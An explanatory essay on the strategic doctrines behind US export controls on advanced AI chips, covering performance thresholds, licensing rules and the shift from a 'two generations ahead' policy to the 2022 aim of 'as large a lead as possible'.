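# Strategic doctrines behind US AI chip controls

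## What the controls cover and what a doctrine has to settle

US AI chip controls are export rules that require companies to get US government permission to supply advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China and certain other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules. It issued the first broad set on October 7, 2022, which *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described as the most expansive export control action in decades. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026.

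Officials have variously described the rules as a response to Chinese weapons, a way to keep a lead in technology, and a way to win customers for American companies. Each account amounts to a doctrine, meaning a government's explanation of what a control is for, whom it targets, how it is supposed to work, and when it should loosen or end. The doctrines have changed faster than the legal mechanisms, so it helps to understand the mechanisms first.

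### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Its basic step is the multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The chip designer Qualcomm (2024) says this operation carries out the formulas at the core of AI work. A large AI model consists mostly of stored numbers, called parameters, and a chip runs the model by multiplying the user's input by those numbers, layer after layer. Manufacturers quote a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, abbreviated TOPS, or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers. "Compute" is the general term for the processing capacity these chips provide.

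Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters as it processes a huge body of text. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the text. A trillion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One Nvidia H200 chip, with a theoretical peak of roughly 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, would need about 1,900 years at that rate. A cluster of 36,000 such chips could in principle finish in under three weeks, though real clusters run well below their peak.

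Clusters of that size exist. The Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the controls, cites a Reuters report on ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. By March 2026 ByteDance was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

Running a finished model also takes many chips, mainly because of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model needs at least eight chips, and a company with millions of users needs many copies.

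### The supply chain and its chokepoints

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, the H200's predecessor. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chip, which has 80 billion transistors, according to *H100*, a specification page from the German computing centre Tübingen ML Cloud. TSMC depends on American design software and production tools, machines from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, and lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuit patterns.

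Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that a government with power over those suppliers can cut others off. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules targeted four chokepoints at once: finished AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for manufacturing them, and the American parts that China would need to build its own manufacturing machines. Restricting the parts matters because a ban on chips alone would only postpone the problem if China could soon equip its own factories.

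CSIS cites a 2021 Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. Money alone would not be enough, since even the leading factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on foreign equipment makers' engineers, who work on site to keep the machines running.

US control over the chip supply chain has two weaknesses. First, several of the chokepoints lie in allied countries, and US officials conceded in 2022 that their unilateral controls would lose effectiveness if other governments did not join. Second, controls give the targeted country a reason to find substitutes. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted in 2021 that export controls would push China to do everything itself within 15 years. The Internet Governance Project reports that Chinese equipment makers' share of their domestic market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024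 and 2025, which still left foreign suppliers with about two thirds. That share covers spending on all equipment, so little can be inferred from it about the few machines that are hardest to copy.

### How a control works

A control on chips starts with a number. Entry 3A090 on BIS's list of controlled goods sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

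TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula multiplies by 2 because industry datasheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Anyone can therefore get the same result by multiplying a datasheet's TOPS or TFLOPS figure by the bit length.

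There is one trap. For the H200, NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, with a footnote: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a technique for skipping some of the calculations in a model, and it inflates the headline speed. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) treats the dense figure, without skipping, as the true performance of the hardware. TPP uses the dense figure too, which for this chip is half the printed one:

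989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the H200 performs twice as many operations per second, so its score is again 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The strictest part of the entry covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, which makes it harder to get round the limit by buying many small chips. A middle band of chips, between these and uncontrolled ones, faces somewhat looser terms.

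TPP measures arithmetic speed and leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same dense speed and so the same TPP, but the H100 moves data to and from memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with 4.8 for the H200. The difference matters when a model is answering users, because the chip often waits for parameters to arrive from memory. BIS added a separate limit on memory bandwidth when it rewrote its policy on sales to China in January 2026.

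A score above the limit triggers a licence requirement for certain destinations, including China, rather than a ban. Ownership also counts, so a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent faces the restrictions on Chinese buyers. Under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces as of August 2026, the exporter files an application with a purchase order and the combined TPP of the goods. If BIS approves, it generally limits the licence to the quantity on the purchase order.

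The licensing decision then depends heavily on the reviewing officials' starting presumption. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. With a presumption of approval, they approve unless they find a reason to refuse, and case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval to most other destinations that needed a licence.

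The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review, provided the exporter met a list of conditions. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200. The H200 still needed a licence, but the bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Changing one phrase in a licensing policy can therefore turn a near-embargo into a managed trade without changing the technical threshold.

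### How US rules reach chips made abroad

An H200 can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a customer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. Washington claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies based on how a product was made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip falls under US rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also does if the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is a product of such technology. In either case, the chip must also be on the control list and the exporter must know where it is going, but since 2025 any destination in the world has satisfied that last condition.

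An older test, known as de minimis, is instead based on how much of a product is controlled American content, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about trade compliance. A chip designed in one foreign country and made in another might contain hardly any such content. The direct product rule can still cover it, because advanced factories almost everywhere use American tools.

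To prevent factories from evading the rule by claiming not to know what they are making, BIS requires contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls until they have specific evidence otherwise. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and that an approved company packages it outside China and the other embargoed countries. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it does not qualify for this exemption.

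The controls described so far apply to shipments of chips. A company that rents time on a chip over a network, known as remote access, imports nothing. BIS did not adopt a dedicated licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies this way until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s.

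### Four questions for any doctrine

The same machinery can serve very different ends. To judge whether a given threshold or licence makes sense, one needs answers to four questions:

1. What outcome does the government want?
2. Which buyers should go without which goods or services?
3. How would going without them produce the outcome?
4. When should the government relax the control?

The outcome a doctrine seeks is often less clear than it sounds. In a 2026 press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security committed itself in a single sentence to spreading American technology worldwide and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) Both aims are reasonable, but a sale to a Chinese company may advance one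 and set back the other, and the statement does not rank them. "Leadership" is also unclear, since it can mean the fastest chips, the most capable models or the most customers, and a policy that helps with one may hurt another.

Deciding which buyers and goods to control is hard because AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the *ChinaTalk* podcast, gave the example of a supercomputer that can run both climate models and ballistic tests. If the seller cannot tell which use a buyer intends, the government can refuse the whole country or try to separate one use from another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done some of each. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos a user sees, on the ground that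 they pose a smaller threat. A data centre abroad may therefore need a licence to let a Chinese company train a language model on its chips but not to let the same company rank videos on them. Because the hardware is the same, the distinction works only as far as the data centre knows what its customer is doing.

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former BIS official, gives the most useful account of how denial works. In an interview published as *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), he compared the new controls with traditional ones, which covered items with an identifiable link to a weapon, such as a component hardened against radiation or tuned to a military radar frequency. The 2022 rules apply several steps earlier. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which in turn need particular machines, software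 and expertise. Wolf had no doubt that the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled items were commercial.

A policy that relies on a long chain of causes gives its target more places to break it. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, buy domestic ones or design models that need less compute. The Internet Governance Project cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as the prominent example of designing such models. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that delay is worth having even if China eventually catches up, but they then have to say how long a delay they expect and what the United States would do with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reasons from a different chain, in which revenue from sales pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. That chain can break too, for instance if Chinese customers buy American chips only until domestic ones are good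 enough.

The question of when to relax the controls tends to get the least attention, although officials face it every year as technology advances. A fixed threshold grows stricter in effect as chips improve, because more of the market rises above it. Earlier governments responded by raising the threshold. In 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised the performance level at which general-purpose microprocessors could go to certain buyers without an individual licence from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second. Raising the threshold as chips improve makes sense if the aim is a steady margin over a rival, but progress at home is no reason to sell more if the aim is the widest possible gap.

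Suppose a Chinese online retailer with no known military ties applies to buy 10,000 H200s after American companies have moved on to a newer generation. Two officials could agree on every fact about the chip and the buyer and still disagree about the sale. An official who wants the largest possible lead should refuse, because the sale would add 158 million TPP to the compute available in China, and chips a generation old can still train models. One who wants the world to build on American technology should approve, because the retailer would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and write its software for Huawei's chips.

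## Before 2022: staying a couple of generations ahead

From the 1990s until 2022, US officials mostly used a sliding scale to control sales of computers and chipmaking equipment to China. China could buy technology a few years behind the best, and the limit rose as the best improved. Officials set the limit above what they judged China could already make or buy from another country. The approach descends from CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies used to withhold advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly revived the approach when it eased restrictions on sales of older chips such as the H200.

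In US export law, a product has "foreign availability" when a rival can get something of comparable quality from suppliers outside US control, in quantities large enough to make an export control ineffective. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) traces the concept to the export acts of 1969 and 1979.

### Why a limited lead seemed enough

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the logic in a 1958 definition, which the journal quotes. Under that definition, export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify what the controlling country gives up, including any military strength of its own. If China can buy an equivalent machine from Germany, an American refusal to sell one doesn't weaken China, and an American company loses a sale. A control that works at first can stop working once foreign competitors catch up, so officials have to keep moving the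 limit.

Sales also pay for research, an argument Nvidia's Jensen Huang still makes. Applied Materials, the world's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, expected to earn 20% of its revenue over the coming decade in China, according to *Export Controls*, an April 2002 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. When an American company loses an order there to a foreign competitor, the competitor also gains money to spend on research.

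Military advantage is relative. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, told a 2019 Senate Banking Committee hearing that the bureau's job was to ensure that adversaries on the battlefield "do not have the very best" (*Export Control Reform Implementation*, 2020). China also wanted large volumes of chips several generations old, mainly for consumer products. Hirschhorn doubted that the United States could stop China from getting these, because it would buy them elsewhere if American suppliers withdrew.

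### Chipmaking equipment

Engineers at the time measured chipmaking progress by feature size, the size of the components on a chip. They counted each standard reduction, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 micron (thousandths of a millimetre), as a new generation. GAO found that US officials aimed to keep Chinese factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art.

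Nobody had written this down as policy. The Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration described the practice to the auditors in March 2001, but the Commerce, Defense and State departments all denied it when they saw a draft of the report. Commerce nevertheless conceded in its detailed comments that it held certain equipment exports to China to two generations behind. Under the published regulations, officials were supposed to approve applications for China unless the goods would contribute directly and significantly to fields such as electronic warfare or air superiority. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, they reviewed nearly $1.6 billion in applications for equipment and materials and refused about 0.5 percent by value.

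The gap between Chinese and American chipmaking narrowed despite US export controls. In 1986 China's best commercial factories were five generations behind, producing 5-micron features while American ones produced 1-micron features. By 2001–02 they were one generation behind, at 0.18 micron compared with 0.13. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found the same one-generation gap six years later, with China's leading company at 65 nanometres and American companies at 45.

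Those figures describe China's best factories. Only about 7% of the chips made in China in 2008 were within one generation of the best, and most were four to seven generations old. That was a wide American lead for consumer goods, but it was less reassuring for weapons, which need fewer chips and often use old ones. In 2002 the new F-22 fighter relied on a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make. The defence experts whom GAO consulted thought China's bigger difficulty was combining components into working weapons, which a lead in chipmaking does not measure.

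The United States missed its two-generation target largely because other countries did not share it. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group of 33 countries that had replaced CoCom, could not veto one another's sales and did not have to respect another member's refusal to allow a sale. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a machine for making specialised chips to a Chinese research institute. The institute bought a similar one from Aixtron in Germany. In 2001 a Shanghai chipmaker grew tired of waiting for a US licence, cancelled its order with the Californian company ETEC and bought from a Swedish supplier. Commerce later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to the same customer.

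Officials could have anticipated such cases with formal studies of foreign availability, but they had completed none for chipmaking equipment since 1987. Companies had stopped requesting them because the last study took several years and was out of date by the time it came out.

The procedure eventually led to looser controls on one type of chipmaking equipment because Chinese companies had begun making it. In 2014 SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, argued that Chinese companies were supplying plasma etching machines, which remove material from a wafer to form circuits, for features of 65 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered the evidence strong enough to open an assessment that September. It invited public comment and had 120 days to report to the commerce secretary, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export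 control review*. The department confirmed foreign availability the following February, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security February 9, 2015* (2015), and prepared a proposal for the Wassenaar members. The bureau then made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian uses.

### Computers

For computers, officials used a performance score in place of generations, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, give the levels above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to China:

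| Year of change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| 2000 (announced) | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in a decade. Some increase was unavoidable, since most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Without the changes, American companies would have needed licences to export office PCs. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for raising the limit to 85,000.

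The 2002 increase is harder to defend. The White House predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which scored about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. For *Export Controls* (2002), a separate audit published that August, GAO contacted the ten manufacturers on the White House's list and found that only one, the American company Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce officials had done no formal study because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The government had based its judgment of foreign availability on a forecast from companies that wanted to sell, and it gave up a control before any foreign company on its own list offered a substitute.

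The State Department replied that the control was futile in any case, because a buyer could link smaller computers into a cluster. Defense Department analysts had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match the performance of a single high-performance machine. Both departments were judging clusters by the military and scientific software of the day, and the comparison would come out differently for AI.

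The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure of calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. The bureau was still raising the limit a decade later.

### The competing aims in the 2018 Act

Congress gave export controls a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's statement of policy, codified in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), contains the main elements of the sliding scale. Officials are to preserve the country's "qualitative military superiority", but they may use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy and only to the extent necessary. They must also maintain American leadership in science and manufacturing, and Congress added that this requires American companies to be competitive in global markets.

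Congress also kept foreign availability as a consideration. It declared that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items widely available abroad, and it ordered the commerce secretary to establish a process for assessing such cases. In *Shaping the Fourth Offset* (2020), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the lawyer Theodore Kassinger described the system as one of "dueling mandates". Officials may use their authority only to further all the listed objectives, but Congress did not rank those objectives or say how much superiority was enough, so an official could cite the same text to justify a two-generation margin or a much larger one.

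The Act also required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Before doing so, officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and whether controls would slow its development at home or limit its spread. Hirschhorn argued that regulators can rarely define an emerging technology precisely enough to control it, and that by the time a technology is foundational, foreign companies usually sell it too.

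### What weakened the belief in a fixed margin

The sliding scale worked best if American officials could tell a civilian buyer from a military one. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military industry, made that harder. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) cites an assessment that the strategy encourages companies and universities to transfer dual-use technology to the Chinese armed forces, sometimes illegally. Concern about such transfers predates the policy's name. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that in 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold an American computer, without a licence, to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. US officials made no checks on exported chipmaking equipment in the five years before GAO's 2002 report. Licence exceptions for civilian uses, like the one for etching machines, depend on separating civilian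 from military use, which Washington had few means of verifying.

State funding weakened the argument from sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the Chinese government adopted a state-financed policy in 2014 to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. This made Chinese customers more likely to buy American products only until domestic ones were good enough. CNAS reports that Chinese leaders cited US measures against Huawei as a reason to redouble their efforts, but GAO had already recorded self-sufficiency in chips as China's stated aim in 2002.

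The growing importance of compute for AI created a different problem. A generation gap limits how good a buyer's chips are, but not how many it can buy, and AI training can be split effectively across thousands of linked chips. If each generation doubles a chip's speed, a company can make up for being two generations behind by buying four times as many chips, provided it can pay for the extra hardware and electricity. The 2006 measure was also poorly suited to AI because it was based on 64-bit calculations, which are useful for scientific simulation, whereas AI chips do much of their work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

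### Warnings about the cost of wider controls

As BIS worked out what to restrict under the 2018 Act, several specialists warned it against going too far. Hirschhorn told the Senate in 2019 that tight unilateral controls could drive research, and eventually production, out of the United States. In *Export Controls* (2020), the trade economist Chad Bown accepted that controls can be the best answer to a genuine threat because they act at its source, but he worried about controls that were too broad, too unpredictable or imposed without allies. He warned that companies might move their laboratories abroad or postpone investment until they knew the rules, while foreign competitors went on supplying China.

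CNAS pointed to satellites as a precedent. American companies had about 75% of the world market before the government tightened its export rules in 1998, and less than half by 2012. In a Commerce Department survey of the space industry, 35% of nearly 1,000 respondents said export controls had cost them sales between 2009 and 2012. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that controls caused the whole decline. Foreign satellite makers might have gained market share anyway, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to report lost sales.

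The comparison is weakest for the chipmaking machines that only a few companies can supply. CNAS itself recommended keeping controls on those machines, but working with allies, targeting China's efforts to build its own industry, and acting only where China had no other way to obtain the technology. CNAS thus kept the test of foreign availability but dropped the idea that China should get everything below a certain generation.

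### The 2021 recommendation

In March 2021, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, still recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. According to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express, the commission wanted to make this longstanding practice formal policy. It also proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each adopt a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking tools, which would address the undercutting that had defeated the two-generation target in the 1990s.

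A commission official told Reuters that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world and that the contest "boils down to semiconductors." Bob Work, the commission's co-chair, gave a more concrete reason. In remarks reproduced by the consultancy WestExec, he said the United States led by two generations in advanced hardware but warned that it was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind. He was referring to Taiwan, whose factories made much of the hardware on which the lead depended. Export controls could not reduce that danger, so the commission also called for more chip manufacturing in the United States.

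The commission had turned the margin into a minimum and proposed stricter ways to defend it, but it still measured success by how many generations the United States was ahead of China. Eighteen months later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that measure and called for as large a lead as possible.

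## September 2022: as large a lead as possible

Sullivan announced the change on September 16, 2022, at a technology summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group that continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Most of the text the White House published dealt with research funding, visas for scientists and cooperation with allies, and only a few sentences concerned the aim of export controls. Sullivan said the United States had long been content with a "relative" advantage in key technologies, staying a couple of generations ahead, and that this no longer suited the times. He said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data.

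Sullivan dropped the idea that a lead over rivals could be big enough. Two weeks later, Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, put the goal differently, saying that the country had to "extend absolute advantage", according to the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022).

Sullivan named three families of technology he expected to matter most in the coming decade, which were computing (including chips, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers", a military term for anything that makes a force more effective than its size would suggest, because progress in them speeds up progress elsewhere. He did not clearly promise the largest possible lead in all three, and his only examples when discussing export controls were chips. In *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, a study from the Global Public Policy Institute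 in Berlin, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) interpret the aim as covering all three families, but they acknowledge that chokepoints like those in chipmaking are very hard to find in biotechnology. The narrower reading is therefore more workable.

The speech explained a policy that was already under way. On August 31 Nvidia had disclosed that the government was restricting sales of its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, told Schneider and Zhang that the speech was a "transformational document", because neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had previously explained what national security meant with respect to China beyond the traditional lists of weapons-related goods. He saw it as a partial return to the Cold War approach, in which controls had a broader strategic purpose.

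### Moving and frozen limits

Sullivan wanted the United States to widen its lead both by advancing faster and by holding China back. He pointed to $52 billion in new federal money for chip manufacturing and research, but he did not say where the limits on China should be or whether they should ever rise. Before the rules appeared, the consultancy Rhodium Group inferred in *Running Target*, from the speech and press leaks, that the White House would hold Chinese factories at 14 nanometres and not raise the limit as technology advanced.

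Suppose the best AI chip scores 100 today and the best score doubles every two years. If China may buy chips two doublings behind the best, the limit starts at 25 and doubles every two years too. A limit frozen at today's best would stay at 100.

| Years from now | Best chip | Moving limit | Gap | Frozen limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 4× | 100 | none |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 4× | 100 | 4× |
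| 10 | 3,200 | 800 | 4× | 100 | 32× |

The frozen limit is the more generous of the two for the first four years. After that the gap keeps doubling, even though officials have changed nothing. Officials can also set a frozen limit well below the best technology from the start, as they did for chipmaking. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the October rules, Gregory Allen noted that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips that year, eight years after Intel. Allen thought the government wanted to go beyond a freeze and push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached, by cutting off spare parts and servicing for SMIC's existing line.

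The figures in the table hold only if China cannot make better chips than it is allowed to buy. If Chinese companies already make chips scoring 25 and double that score every two years, they reach 100 in year four. The frozen limit then stops mattering, and the gap stays at four times. If they double the score every three years, they reach 100 in year six, and the gap after ten years is about 13 times instead of 32. A frozen limit on chips therefore works only as long as something else, such as the controls on manufacturing equipment, also slows China's chip industry.

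### The A100, H100 and B200

Nvidia's chips have improved faster than the example assumes. The October 2022 rules set the total processing performance (TPP) threshold at 4,800, just below the score of the A100, which was then two years old. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the B200's speed as 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | Year introduced | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
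|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

The scores in the table imply a doubling about every 1.4 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a similar doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit calculations across Nvidia's data-centre chips since the mid-2000s. If that pace continued, a frozen limit would produce a gap of about 127 times after ten years.

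Some of this growth comes from using more silicon, which a buyer of older chips can partly match by buying more of them. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and each piece scores 18,000, only about 14% more than an H100.

The first version of the rules required a licence only for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so it set no limit on TPP alone. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under those terms the best American chip of 2025, the B300, would have been only 3.54 times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) records that BIS closed this route a year later by making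 a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own to require a licence and adding a test of performance per unit of chip area. Under the version of the rules in force in 2025, the B300 was 23.6 times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could sell to China.

A Chinese chip has meanwhile surpassed the American threshold. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. That gives the 910C a TPP of roughly 12,000, two and a half times the threshold. But the institute also estimated that China would make only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power. By then the controls were limiting the number of good chips China had more than the quality of its best chip.

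### Why a fixed margin no longer seemed enough

Sullivan mainly argued that advances in computing build on one another. Better hardware, algorithms and data were leading to discoveries in almost every science, so a country that fell behind in chips could expect to fall behind in other fields too. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow who responded to Chhabra, identified the underlying belief that it is better to start an innovation than to follow, even quickly. She added that governments can make innovation more likely but cannot control who innovates.

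History gives some reason to doubt that such a lead can last. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution and still failed to keep it from rivals in America and continental Europe. But a spinning machine is far easier to copy than a modern chip factory, so the British case is better evidence against a permanent lead than against a ten-year one.

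A more specific argument for the controls concerned AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the assumption behind the 2022 limits as a simple equation, in which AI performance equals chip quality times chip quantity. Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chhabra told the Brookings audience that the restrictions covered computing power and the speed of connections between chips because of what some countries might do with large language models and in weapons development.

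In late 2022 the compute needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the requirement grows about 28-fold in four years. If chips double in speed every two years, a developer who can always buy the newest ones needs seven times as many after four years, while a developer limited to the chips it started with needs 28 times as many.

A frozen limit thus makes an advanced model more expensive to build, but not impossible. The extra cost is smaller than the gap between individual chips suggests, because weaker chips are cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 23.6-fold gap of 2025 shrinks to about fivefold when they compare performance per dollar. Chinese developers can narrow the gap further with better engineering. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised its training to cope with the slow connections between them.

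### The debate over timing

Some critics accepted that the United States might one day have to cut China off from American chips but thought 2022 was too early. They argued that if AI needed more compute every year, China would grow more dependent on those chips, and a later cutoff would hurt more. The fullest reply was *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), by Martijn Rasser of CNAS and Kevin Wolf, whose law firm represented many of the affected companies.

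They argued that nobody could predict the best moment to act, especially against a country that hides its progress. Researchers had strong financial reasons to find methods that needed less compute, and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. The H100, a large improvement on the A100, was about to reach the market, and waiting would have let China buy it in bulk.

The critics were right about the trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large models still double every six to ten months. But waiting would not necessarily have been wiser, because China was using the time to stockpile. Allen reported in October 2022 that Chinese companies were buying chipmaking equipment far in excess of expected demand. Wolf suspected that fear of stockpiling was one reason BIS put its rules into effect immediately, without the usual public comment. According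 to Klumpp and Hensing, ASML's later sales figures also showed a rush of Chinese orders for slightly older lithography machines before restrictions on them began. Once Washington had decided to act, any delay gave Chinese buyers more time to stockpile, so even Sullivan's speech was a risk because it gave them three weeks' notice.

Another argument for waiting was that the allies had not yet agreed. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could develop substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, so Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023. The same kind of undercutting had defeated the two-generation target. Acting before the allies agreed also conflicted with what Chhabra had said a week before the rules appeared, that it made no sense to restrict a technology if a foreign company would simply take over the sales.

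The Dutch government was not convinced that tools for making mostly commercial chips were a threat, and Japan had no incentive to act without the Dutch. Rasser and Wolf thought that by restricting its own companies first, the United States had shown it was willing to make sacrifices for the policy. Japan and the Netherlands adopted equipment controls in 2023, so acting first did not prevent an agreement, but it left China several months to buy equipment from them.

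### The Russian precedent

Sullivan's other new claim was that export controls could be more than preventive. They could also be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries and, over time, weakening them on the battlefield. He cited the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on technology sales to Russia earlier that year, after it invaded Ukraine. He said these had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

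Imposing costs on a rival went beyond the aim of a large lead, because it means making the rival worse off, and a country can keep its lead while its rival prospers. Allen did not think the October rules went that far with China as a whole, since Washington was not using its power over chips to force the country into a recession.

The dishwasher story only weakly supports either aim. It suggests that Russia was short of chips, but also that it found substitutes. Dishwashers use simple, old chips, which the new policy left China free to make and buy. Sullivan gave no figures for the effect on Russian weapons production.

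William Reinsch, who holds a chair in international business at CSIS, raised a different doubt within days. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he argued that the Russia measures were a response to a crisis, while dealing with China required a longer and more carefully built strategy that the allies might not join. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had united the allies quickly, but China had done nothing comparable that year and was a far bigger customer.

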